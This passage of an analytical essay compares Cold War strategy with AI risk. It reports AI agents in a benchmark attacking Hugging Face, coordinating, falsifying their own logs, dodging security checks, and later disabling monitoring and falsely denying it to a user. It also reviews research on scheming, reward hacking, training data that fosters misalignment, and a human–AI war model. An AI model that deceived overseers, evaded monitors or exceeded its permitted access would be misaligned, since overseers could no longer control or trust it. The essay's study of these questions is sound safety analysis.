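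The lack of human intent may also matter legally. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins points out that hacking a website is a crime when done knowingly, and that OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face. He was not excusing the company, and he thought its announcement was mostly publicity.

### The case for an opponent

Unlike an overheating reactor, the agents had a coordinator, which handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. Agents specialised, kept each other's notes, and agreed on ways to put a project on hold or veto it. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the other agents.

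The agents also knew that they were doing things they weren't allowed to do. Most of the evidence for this comes from their chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and left, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation. But scruples rarely changed what the agents did. In the records that the investigators searched, at most six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

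At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records contain entries that agents faked, although all the examples the investigators found were small trials. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage to swap it. She calls relying only on securing the test environment a "losing battle" in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, because more capable agents with the same motives would look for the remaining holes.

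The events of early July support her. OpenAI's engineers closed the route that agents had been using, which also erased the agents' messages. Within two days, by 8 July, agents in the new round of tests had found another way to communicate and another way out. A repair to a faulty valve usually lasts longer than that. Wohlstetter would have expected an air force to adapt to a new defence in this way, but not a storm.

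Cotra, speaking only for herself, went further and wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt more than half of the way to a full AI takeover. This is an impression, and its accuracy depends on how hard the remaining steps are. The agents wrote openly about their plans in chains of thought that OpenAI could read, and both investigations found little sign that they tried to mislead human reviewers. The same skills would be far more dangerous in agents that did try to mislead reviewers, which seems to be her main concern.

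The agents were opponents of the scorer, since they studied it, guessed how it would respond and planned around it. They also dodged automatic security checks that blocked their next step. Their chains of thought contain much less about what staff at OpenAI or Hugging Face might do, so it would be an exaggeration to say they were fighting either company.

### A check that did not exist

The agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that OpenAI was not using. They had been told to use only the intended flaw and that other methods would fail. Some had also read the published paper and code for ExploitGym, which describe a check on how the agent obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had worked out in the first few hours and received full marks. Their effort did not improve their scores, and OpenAI calls it a "failed metagame",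 meaning that they tried to outguess the test and guessed wrong.

Critics of the nuclear strategists found that governments misperceived each other. In this attack, the agents misperceived the scorer, and the humans did not know it. The agents' mistake was similar to that of the American analysts in the missile gap. They could not see the scorer, so they reconstructed it from a document about how such a scorer ought to work. They discussed their theory at length, and their plans became more elaborate, but the theory did not become more accurate.

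The instructions also worked like a bluff, though nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended one. The agents believed they faced a penalty that OpenAI was not set up to impose. Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles had a similar effect. In both cases the other side understood the message well enough, but responded worse than it would have without it.

The agents' false belief made this attack worse, but they were already willing to cheat, so knowing the truth would not necessarily have made them safe. They would probably have submitted the flags and stopped without attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI would then have recorded hundreds of false successes, perhaps without noticing. If the same thing happens in training, the model learns to cheat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks something like this had already happened. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*,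 quotes his explanation that a scoring program that fails to detect the cheating "pays out anyway", which makes such cheating more likely.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long for a person to read, and gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent had disguised malicious material with an innocent description, and the analysis agent failed to say plainly that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident they would have noticed any.

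The investigation relied on a copy of one of the models under investigation, so it had the same weakness as the radar and the bomber at Thule. Whatever made the model unreliable in July might also have made its analysis unreliable in August. The researchers had little choice, since they had six days to go through more than 70,000 messages and files. They also checked some passages by hand.

The arrangement with OpenAI also limited the investigation. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, and they looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, so their study did not cover the improvised messages of May or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They could not run the main model and did not study how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and allowed them at most thirty direct quotations from the chains of thought.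 The investigators state that the cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in places they mark in the text.

They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. They also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Sagan described a similar reluctance to report near misses in the military.

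### What did the agents want?

In July, before any outsider had seen the transcripts, The Decoder reported that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. This was a sensible inference from the agents' actions, but according to Wijk and colleagues it was mostly wrong. They say the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn about the scorer. OpenAI's account, published the same day as theirs, still gives the search for solutions online as a primary cause of the attack.

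Both explanations have some support. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared equipment or login details | 66 |
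| To see what might turn up | 44 |
| To carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| To reset the program under attack | 25 |
| To help the other agents | 21 |

That is nearly four reasons per agent. The system classified about 60 agents as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or records, but the investigators had no time to check its work closely and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them. Some had simply come across a large group of agents at work and joined in.

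Agents also took on purposes from one another. One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and carried on. OpenAI concluded that the group was not a perfectly coherent intelligence, and the agents often overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to stop.

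### The later cases

OpenAI treats the attack as a "warning shot" and has since published other cases, 19 of them by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had discovered many of them only months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had at first refused it access. In another, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, after reasoning that the owner had in effect abandoned the money. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a less serious example found by outside researchers, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had left 18,000 posts on a German message board. The damage in July was exceptional, but these cases make it harder to regard the attack as a freak event, because agents were ignoring limits and improvising ways to communicate elsewhere too.

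In October OpenAI reported two more cases, both involving its own safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent, which had earlier been told not to send messages during a search, took this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team while doing a repair. Another was moving a program to a new system and removed the monitoring so that the result would match a model version, then falsely told the user that it had not. OpenAI said that this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning excessive determination to finish a job with no aim of escaping supervision, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

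The benign reading is plausible for the first case, where the agent applied an instruction too widely. The false denial is more troubling. A model may misreport its work because it has lost track of what it did or because the truth would count against it, and a single case isn't enough to tell which. One way to find out would be to test whether such agents behave differently when they have reason to think nobody is monitoring them. OpenAI says it is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

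Even if the benign reading is correct, it is only partly reassuring. OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day the company linked its agents to the attack, that persistence gives models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. An agent that disables a safeguard because it is in the way leaves the system as unprotected as one that disables it to avoid being caught.

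### Which objections apply

The neglected-accident objection applies fully here. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chains of thought, but it was not running them on these tests. It says that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, running the agents with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could reduce their tendency to compromise computer systems during the test by a factor of more than 100. These results suggest that ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal, although such results are easier to obtain after an attack than before one.

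Most of what the strategists and their critics said about resolve and reassurance has little to do with this case. The agents were not testing whether OpenAI would stand firm, and they did not fear an attack, so OpenAI had no such fear to ease. Threatening to shut them down might not have deterred them. One agent with a large part of its budget left reasoned that its own chances were already close to nothing, wrote "Sacrifice rational," and agreed to end its run early for the benefit of the others.

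Schelling's point that an opponent needs a tolerable alternative is still useful. An agent given an impossible task had no acceptable way to stop, because it would score zero whether it failed honestly or was caught cheating. OpenAI is now training its models to report broken tasks and rewarding them when they do. This changes what the agents gain from honesty without relying on their beliefs about the company's intentions.

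The self-made-enemy objection does not fit in its original form, because OpenAI's precautions did not frighten its agents into hostility. If anything, the company had expected too little trouble, and it helped create the problem by rewarding cheating it had failed to notice. Expecting a strict check did push the agents towards falsifying their records, which is a reason to be careful about what a model learns about the checks on it, but not a reason to stop checking.

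Individual agents often weighed risks and benefits quite carefully. One gave up an experiment because it put the chance of a gain below one in twenty and the risk of failure at perhaps one in five. But together the agents spent days on a problem that did not exist. An analyst who saw only the outcome might have thought they planned to steal test answers or seize computers, though neither was the purpose of the whole group. Jervis's warning about seeing too much central planning in a rival's actions applies fully to these agents, even though one of them was handing out assignments. It may also apply to a single model, since some of its failures may be random errors that serve no goal.

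## Two experiments on how misaligned models fail

An AI model that fails a task may fail in the same way every time or differently each time. Consistent failure could mean that the model is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, which would make it something like an opponent. Inconsistent failure looks more like a mechanical malfunction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of models' error comes from inconsistency and concludes that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents.

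In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models learn to misbehave from text about misbehaving AI. If they do, people who publish warnings about dangerous AI may be helping to produce it, and the self-made-enemy objection would apply to machines as well as to rival states.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

The phrase "hot mess" comes from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In 2023 he conjectured that more intelligent agents behave less consistently. Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tried to test this by asking models the same question many times and comparing the answers.

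A model's error has two parts, bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Total error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its answers vary but average out to the right one.

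Suppose a question has four options and A is right. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the sum of the squared differences from the right answer, so choosing B gives an error of (0 − 1)² + (1 − 0)² = 2. A model that always chooses B has an error of 2, all of it bias, and an incoherence of 0.

A model that chooses each of the four options equally often is wrong three times in four, so its error is ¾ × 2 = 1.5. Its average answer is ¼ for each option, which differs from the right answer by (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75. Each single answer differs from the average by the same amount, so the variance is also 0.75 and the incoherence is 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5.

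| How the model answers | Error | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four options equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| B eight times in nine, otherwise A | 1.78 | 1.58 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| A eight times in nine, otherwise B | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.89 |

The last two models change their answers equally often, but the one that is usually right scores about eight times as high on error-incoherence. The measure describes what a model's mistakes look like, but not how often it makes them or how much its answers vary overall.

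### What the measurements showed

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For the multiple-choice questions, their main measure used logarithms instead of squares, but squared error gave similar results.

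Incoherence rose as models wrote more reasoning before answering and as agents took more actions. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but much more of their error came from scatter. Sonnet 4 switched between accepting and resisting disconnection on almost every attempt at one safety question.

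The effect of model size depended on the experiment. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest was noisy. On hard general-knowledge questions, incoherence also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

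Averaging several attempts, which researchers call ensembling, reduced incoherence. In a test using 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If the random guesser in the table averaged four answers at a time, its variance would fall from 0.75 to about 0.19 and its incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2, but it would still be guessing at random. Averaging is also of little use to an agent that acts in the world, because the agent usually can't undo an action and try again.

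### The forecast of industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues inferred that when advanced AI fails at long, difficult tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently. In their online summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down. The meltdown happens without anyone having a hostile goal, because the AI's own goal isn't stable.

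If they are right, the objection that nuclear strategists neglected accidents matters more than the objections about opponents. A researcher who pictures an AI steadily working towards the wrong goal would also repeat the strategists' mistake, by assuming the AI is more consistent than it is.

The forecast has a large exception. The authors think it applies to goals that developers did not train into the model, but they worry about models that competently pursue a badly chosen training objective. As a model improves, its variance and its failures to learn the objective should both shrink, so most of the remaining error would come from any fault in the objective itself. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in ways its developers did not intend.

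The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face falls partly within this exception, because OpenAI had accidentally rewarded some cheating in training. It doesn't look much like the French poetry story, since the agents pursued a common goal for days despite lapses in coordination. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra notes that some of their projects outlasted the agents working on them.

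The attack also shows a limit of averaging. Averaging helps when each attempt makes its own mistakes, but agents that can talk to one another may adopt the same mistake. Most of the error is then shared, and averaging more answers will not remove it.

### Does the measure show what it seems to show?

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed criticism of the results on model size. They used the original code to score invented answers. A model that was right eight times out of nine got an incoherence score of 1.000, while a model that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine got 0.125.

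This can make incoherence rise as models improve. Suppose two models each answer ten questions ten times. The smaller model always gives the same wrong answer to four of the questions and gets each of the others right seven times in ten. It makes 58 errors, of which 18 depart from its usual answer, so its incoherence is roughly 18/58, or 0.31. The larger model gets every question right nine times in ten. It makes ten errors, all of which depart from its usual answer, so its incoherence is about 1. That is about three times the smaller model's score, even though the larger model departs from its usual answer 10 times rather than 18.

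Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of the three families. They found the same pattern on the science questions.

This criticism seems right, since the data do not show that larger models behave less consistently overall. But error-incoherence is still meaningful. If a capable model fails rarely and unpredictably, an engineer needs to know that, because she cannot fix the model by finding one wrong answer and correcting it.

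The result on reasoning length is more robust, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the cause lies in the questions rather than the models. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two answers to a question, while a longer one can support more, so answers would vary more across attempts with long reasoning.

An experiment with a graduate economics exam gives some independent support to the finding by Hägele and colleagues. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that when an exam task contained a misleading detail, models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer across five rounds, while reasoning models' errors were less consistent. The detail reduced accuracy at least as much in the reasoning models. However, the study compares types of models rather than longer and shorter attempts by one model.

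Even if the scatter is real, it may have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes between an agent that loses track of an instruction, one that never looks for the information it needs, and one that understands the situation but has faulty values. It proposes repeating the instruction just before the risky decision to see whether the agent follows it. This test could be useful in the French poetry case, since a reminder might be enough for a distracted operator but would not stop one that wanted a meltdown.

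The models are also old, since Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025 and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. Graham and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5, on 175 short questions chosen to leave little room for ambiguity or indifference, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked each question 20 times. Each of the 16 mainstream models they tested held a single position on between 71 and 94 per cent of the questions.

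This does not show that newer models are consistent on difficult tasks, because the questions were short and many had answers that companies train their models to give. Still, the results are a reason to repeat the 2025 measurements on current models before assuming they still hold.

Models that researchers had deliberately made worse contradicted themselves much more often. One, trained to write insecure computer code, gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when Graham and colleagues repeatedly asked who it was. Another, trained on facts from Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. Many experiments use such models to represent misaligned AI, but we may learn little from them about a system that pursues one bad goal consistently. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency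 in the two models on which Graham and colleagues tried it.

### Does a capable AI have to pursue one goal?

The dispute over the measurements is part of an older argument about what intelligence requires. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the word "incoherence" suggests confused or self-defeating behaviour, when the experiment measured only how much of a model's error came from variance rather than bias. A model with almost no bias and slightly more variance would score as very incoherent even if it rarely failed. RobertM saw no reason to expect such a model to be bad at pursuing goals that conflict with ours.

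One of the paper's authors conceded in the same discussion that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence, and the authors revised the summary. But the author who replied defended the main idea, arguing that a powerful model whose errors are mostly variance is safer than one whose errors are mostly bias, because its bad behaviour is less likely to be consistent between copies or over time.

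This is somewhat reassuring if a catastrophe requires many copies to pursue the same goal for months, but less so if a single run can do the damage. The experiments mostly compare separate attempts at a task, so an agent that competently carried out a different harmful plan each time would still look incoherent.

RobertM also complained that the paper assumes away scheming models, which hide their aims. The author answered that scheming counts as bias, since a schemer consistently brings about an outcome we do not want. That is correct as a definition, but the tests could easily miss a schemer, because one that gave the right answers whenever it suspected a test would add nothing to the measured bias.

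The deeper disagreement is about whether training produces optimisers, systems whose actions steadily push the world towards a particular outcome. Hägele and colleagues note that almost none of the possible systems that change over time are optimisers. RobertM replied, quoting Claude, that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and training has produced those. The author agreed and said this was the point, because developers have to work for every useful property and nobody knows whether consistency or the right goal will be harder to train.

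Other participants argued that companies are already working hard on consistency because they are selling agents that can carry out long projects, and a data centre full of brilliant AI workers would be worth little if none of them could stick to a plan. This argument is persuasive about consistency within a project, but it doesn't show that all of an AI's projects must serve a single purpose. One participant observed that Google is far more capable than it was when it had fewer than ten employees, even though it pursues its aims less coherently.

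Evidence about models' preferences is mixed too. Graham and colleagues cite experiments by Mantas Mazeika and others, who gave models thousands of choices between two options and found that a stable set of preferences explained larger models' choices better. But Elena Ajayi and others found that a model that prefers one option to another often fails to prefer an improved version of the first. Models that fail this test do not have the kind of preferences that game theory usually assumes.

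An opponent can be dangerous without them, however. In 1965 the United States bombed North Vietnam even though American officials could not agree on what they wanted from Hanoi. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* doubts that most AI risk researchers assume a smart AI will be consistent. An AI much more capable than the people around it could harm them even if its actions undermined one another. The calculating-opponent objection is therefore a good reply to predictions that rely on an AI following one goal for years, but a weak reply to the claim that capable AI is dangerous.

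### Training models on stories about AI

Tice and colleagues studied whether what people write about AI changes how AI behaves. They use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that text about misaligned AI makes models less aligned. A language model learns by predicting large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If most of the AI systems in that text deceive people or resist shutdown, a model predicting what an AI assistant would do may predict deception or resistance, and act that way.

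The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens each (words or parts of words). One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out text about AI and about sinister non-human intelligences such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version, and behaving well for the other.

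The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so the researchers used them to test whether the effect carried over to new questions.

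| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions matched to the documents | Misaligned choices, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and that effect carried over to the new questions. Removing text about AI helped less. Adding bad examples raised the rate by only six points on the matched questions and not at all on the new ones.

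A model choosing at random between two options would pick the misaligned action half the time, so a model that picked it 51 per cent of the time need not have acquired any general preference for bad behaviour. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that text can improve a model than that extra stories about dangerous AI make it worse. The fall from 45 to 31 per cent after filtering is the best evidence that existing text about AI does some harm.

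Before releasing a model, companies train it further after this stage, on conversations and on examples of good and bad answers. Tice and colleagues did the same with all four versions. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained earlier on good examples chose it 9 per cent of the time.

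The model trained on bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. But when they added the bad examples late in the first stage of training instead of throughout, misalignment increased, and the increase lasted through the later training.

Training each version took roughly 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, so the researchers could not repeat it to see how much the results vary by chance. The test measures what a model selects in a one-step quiz, which may differ from what it would do as an agent with access to real computers.

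### A small amount of contrary training

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, and trained the largest model on documents about a charter of egalitarian rules. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same decision. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

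Then they repeated the later training with 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, changed to favour profit over the charter. After this training, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, its answers were still accurate about the rules and endorsed them about as often as before.

So documents can shape a model's motives, but a little contrary training can undo their effect on its actions without changing what it says. After such training, a model might still score well on a quiz like Tice's but no longer behave as the score is supposed to predict. OpenAI's accidental rewards for cheating were this kind of contrary training.

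Other evidence suggests that associations in text also matter in more realistic training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned reward hacking became misaligned more generally. Additional training made them behave well in ordinary conversation, but they still misbehaved as agents. Documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character eliminated the wider misalignment. The models had apparently learned from human writing that people who cheat are bad in other ways, and generalised from that.

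### Another way to make an enemy

The Cold War form of the self-made-enemy objection requires a rival that watches us, as Soviet planners watched the American build-up after 1961. The models that Tice and colleagues trained made no inferences about anyone's intentions, and influencing them did not require any fear or knowledge of their developers. A story by a science-fiction writer who had never met an AI developer could influence them as much as a company's security policy.

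The objection therefore applies to AI, but the mechanism is imitation rather than fear, so the remedy is different. A government that has alarmed a rival can try to reassure it. Reassurance wouldn't help with a model that imitates a villain, because the model isn't alarmed, but its developer can choose what it learns from. Washington never had that control over the Soviet General Staff. Stories about trustworthy AI reduced misaligned choices even though they were fictional, while stories about peaceful Americans would presumably have had less effect on Soviet planners.

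These results also don't support keeping quiet about the risks. Good examples worked better than filtering, and many of them showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, so the model still learned what the danger was. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, has warned that the problem may get worse when models begin to classify themselves as superhuman AI, which people tend to write about more negatively. This is a conjecture, but developers could test it before relying on such models.

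Text about AI may cause trouble even when models don't imitate it. OpenAI's agents used the published description of a scorer as information about an adversary, which is much closer than imitation to what Soviet planners did. Tice and colleagues think developers may still need to filter out detailed accounts of how they monitor models' reasoning, because a model could use them to work out when someone is watching.

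## A model of war between humans and AI systems

An AI system that pursued its own goals, predicted how people would respond and had the power to resist them would be an opponent in the full sense. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a theory about wars between states to such systems and concludes that there is a significant chance of war with humans, even if both sides reason well. He considers only AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, reason strategically and have power roughly comparable to humanity's. He defines war as large-scale, sustained violence for some purpose, which could be a guerrilla campaign or a civil war.

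Goldstein draws heavily on Schelling, so it is worth asking whether the old criticisms of Schelling apply to him too.

### Why anyone fights

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) started by asking why two sides fight when war destroys things they both want. They could have agreed beforehand on whatever division the war would produce and avoided the destruction.

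Fearon imagines two people who have to divide $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for a 50 per cent chance of taking all of it. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

The same reasoning applies to a stake worth 1 and any chance of winning. If an AI would win with probability *p* at a cost of *a*, war is worth *p* − *a* to it, and it will accept no smaller share. If war would cost humans *h*, it is worth 1 − *p* − *h* to them, so they will concede up to *p* + *h*. The bargaining range lies between these limits, and its width is *a* + *h*, the total cost of the war. If the AI's chance is 0.5 and each side's cost is 0.1, any share for the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting. A stronger AI would get a larger share, but its strength alone would not cause a war.

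The argument assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the stake can be divided. A throne is hard to share, but rivals can usually reach a compromise through payments or taking turns, and Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to allocate building contracts. Powell (2006) argued that cases of indivisible stakes are really cases in which the parties cannot commit to a bargain. That leaves two main explanations for war between rational opponents. They may disagree about who would win and be unable to resolve it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement.

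### Disagreeing about the odds

Suppose that war would again cost each side 0.1. The AI puts its chance of winning at 0.7, so it expects 0.6 from war and demands at least that much. Humans put the AI's chance at 0.4 and their own at 0.6. They expect 0.5 from war, so they will concede at most 0.5, and no bargain satisfies both sides. This happens whenever the AI's estimate of its own chance exceeds the humans' estimate of it by more than the total cost of the war. Here the estimates differ by 0.3 and the total cost is 0.2. If the war would cost each side 0.2, a bargain would be possible despite the disagreement.

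Goldstein gives many reasons to expect such disagreements. Developers measure AI systems with tests whose scores do not translate into a chance of victory. Nobody has fought this kind of war, much of it might take place on computer networks, and AI systems often behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike their training. Humans may also be overconfident. Someone who thinks of AI as a docile tool will be certain of winning and see no reason to negotiate.

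These are good reasons to expect mistakes, but some of them do not fit the theory. Fearon argued that fully rational parties with the same information would agree on the odds. If they disagree because the problem is complicated or they analyse it differently, their rationality is limited. Rational parties disagree only when one of them knows something the other does not, and has a reason to conceal or misrepresent it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were about even. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but revealing its plans would have made them less likely to work, and the Russians would not have believed mere claims about the quality of Japanese troops.

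An AI could be in a similar position, because if it proved that it could break into a power grid, engineers would repair the flaw it had used. This is a stronger argument than Goldstein's point that humans and AI systems may analyse data differently. He says his analysis shows that war could happen even if both sides play their best strategies, but several of his reasons assume that at least one side does not.

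### A bargain that the AI would outgrow

Humans and an AI could agree about the odds and still fight. Suppose humans would have a 0.7 probability of winning a war now, but only 0.2 in a few years.

| | Humans' chance of winning | Value of war to humans | Value of war to the AI | Share humans could get by bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Later | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

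Humans expect 0.6 from fighting now and at most 0.3 from a later bargain, so they do better by attacking now. A permanent agreement that gave them 0.65 would be better for both sides than an immediate war, but the AI would have no reason to keep it once it was strong enough to demand 0.7 or more for itself. In Fearon's account, a declining power starts a preventive war because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, whether or not it expects an attack. The rising power can sometimes prevent the war by making large concessions at the start, but not if the expected shift in power is too large compared with the losses from fighting. An AI that foresaw a preventive attack might also strike first.

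Goldstein expects the power of AI systems to grow quickly and perhaps suddenly. More data and computing improve them fairly predictably, but particular abilities sometimes appear without warning, and AI systems that improve other AI systems could speed up the process. Some agreements would themselves shift power. An AI would be weaker in every later negotiation if it let humans install an off switch, and humans would be the weaker side if they let it improve itself.

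### Limiting a war that has started

Even enemies at war may both want to limit the fighting. Goldstein represents their choice with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI limits the war | AI wages total war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans limit the war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| Humans wage total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Each side does best by doing the same as the other. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do so, so the result depends on what each expects. Schelling thought that people often solve such problems with a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. When people have to name the same positive number without talking to each other, they tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a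 focal point. China and the United States fought each other in Korea without attacking each other's territory.

Limits on war work best when both sides have similar things to lose. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, and biological weapons would not affect it. Its data centres may be in human cities, so humans might be unable to attack it without killing many people. Goldstein fears that a war with so few natural stopping places would become total.

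Fearon doubted that two states would go to war just because they failed to coordinate, since they could talk to each other. That doesn't refute Goldstein, who uses focal points mainly to explain why a war would escalate. But he may exaggerate how foreign human conventions would be to an AI. A system that had learned from human writing would probably know that armies are supposed to spare hospitals. The harder problem is that an AI would have no hospitals of its own for humans to threaten in retaliation.

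### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce disagreement about the odds, Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, more research on how models work internally, and war games that include AI systems. To prevent sudden shifts in power, he would limit how fast AI improves and how far AI systems may improve one another. To create focal points, he would keep civilian and military AI separate and perhaps give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. He also revives Szilárd's 1955 proposal to publish price lists for attacks, in which each human city might correspond to a particular cluster of computers. He would encourage trade between humans and AI systems. He would also include AI systems in democratic institutions, because democracies rarely fight one another.

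Some of these remedies conflict. A territory for AI systems might help contain a war, but it would also give them a base and a common interest. Goldstein elsewhere wants to keep them from acting together by giving them different designs and attaching them to existing countries. Limiting the growth of their capabilities seems the soundest remedy, because it would slow the shift in power whatever the AI wanted. A rising AI might even accept such a limit. Fearon observed that a rising power can have a reason to limit its own strength if this saves it from attack.

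Goldstein's analysis is also little help in estimating how likely a war would be. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Humans and AI systems could face every problem on Goldstein's list and still avoid fighting.

### Less evidence than about Moscow

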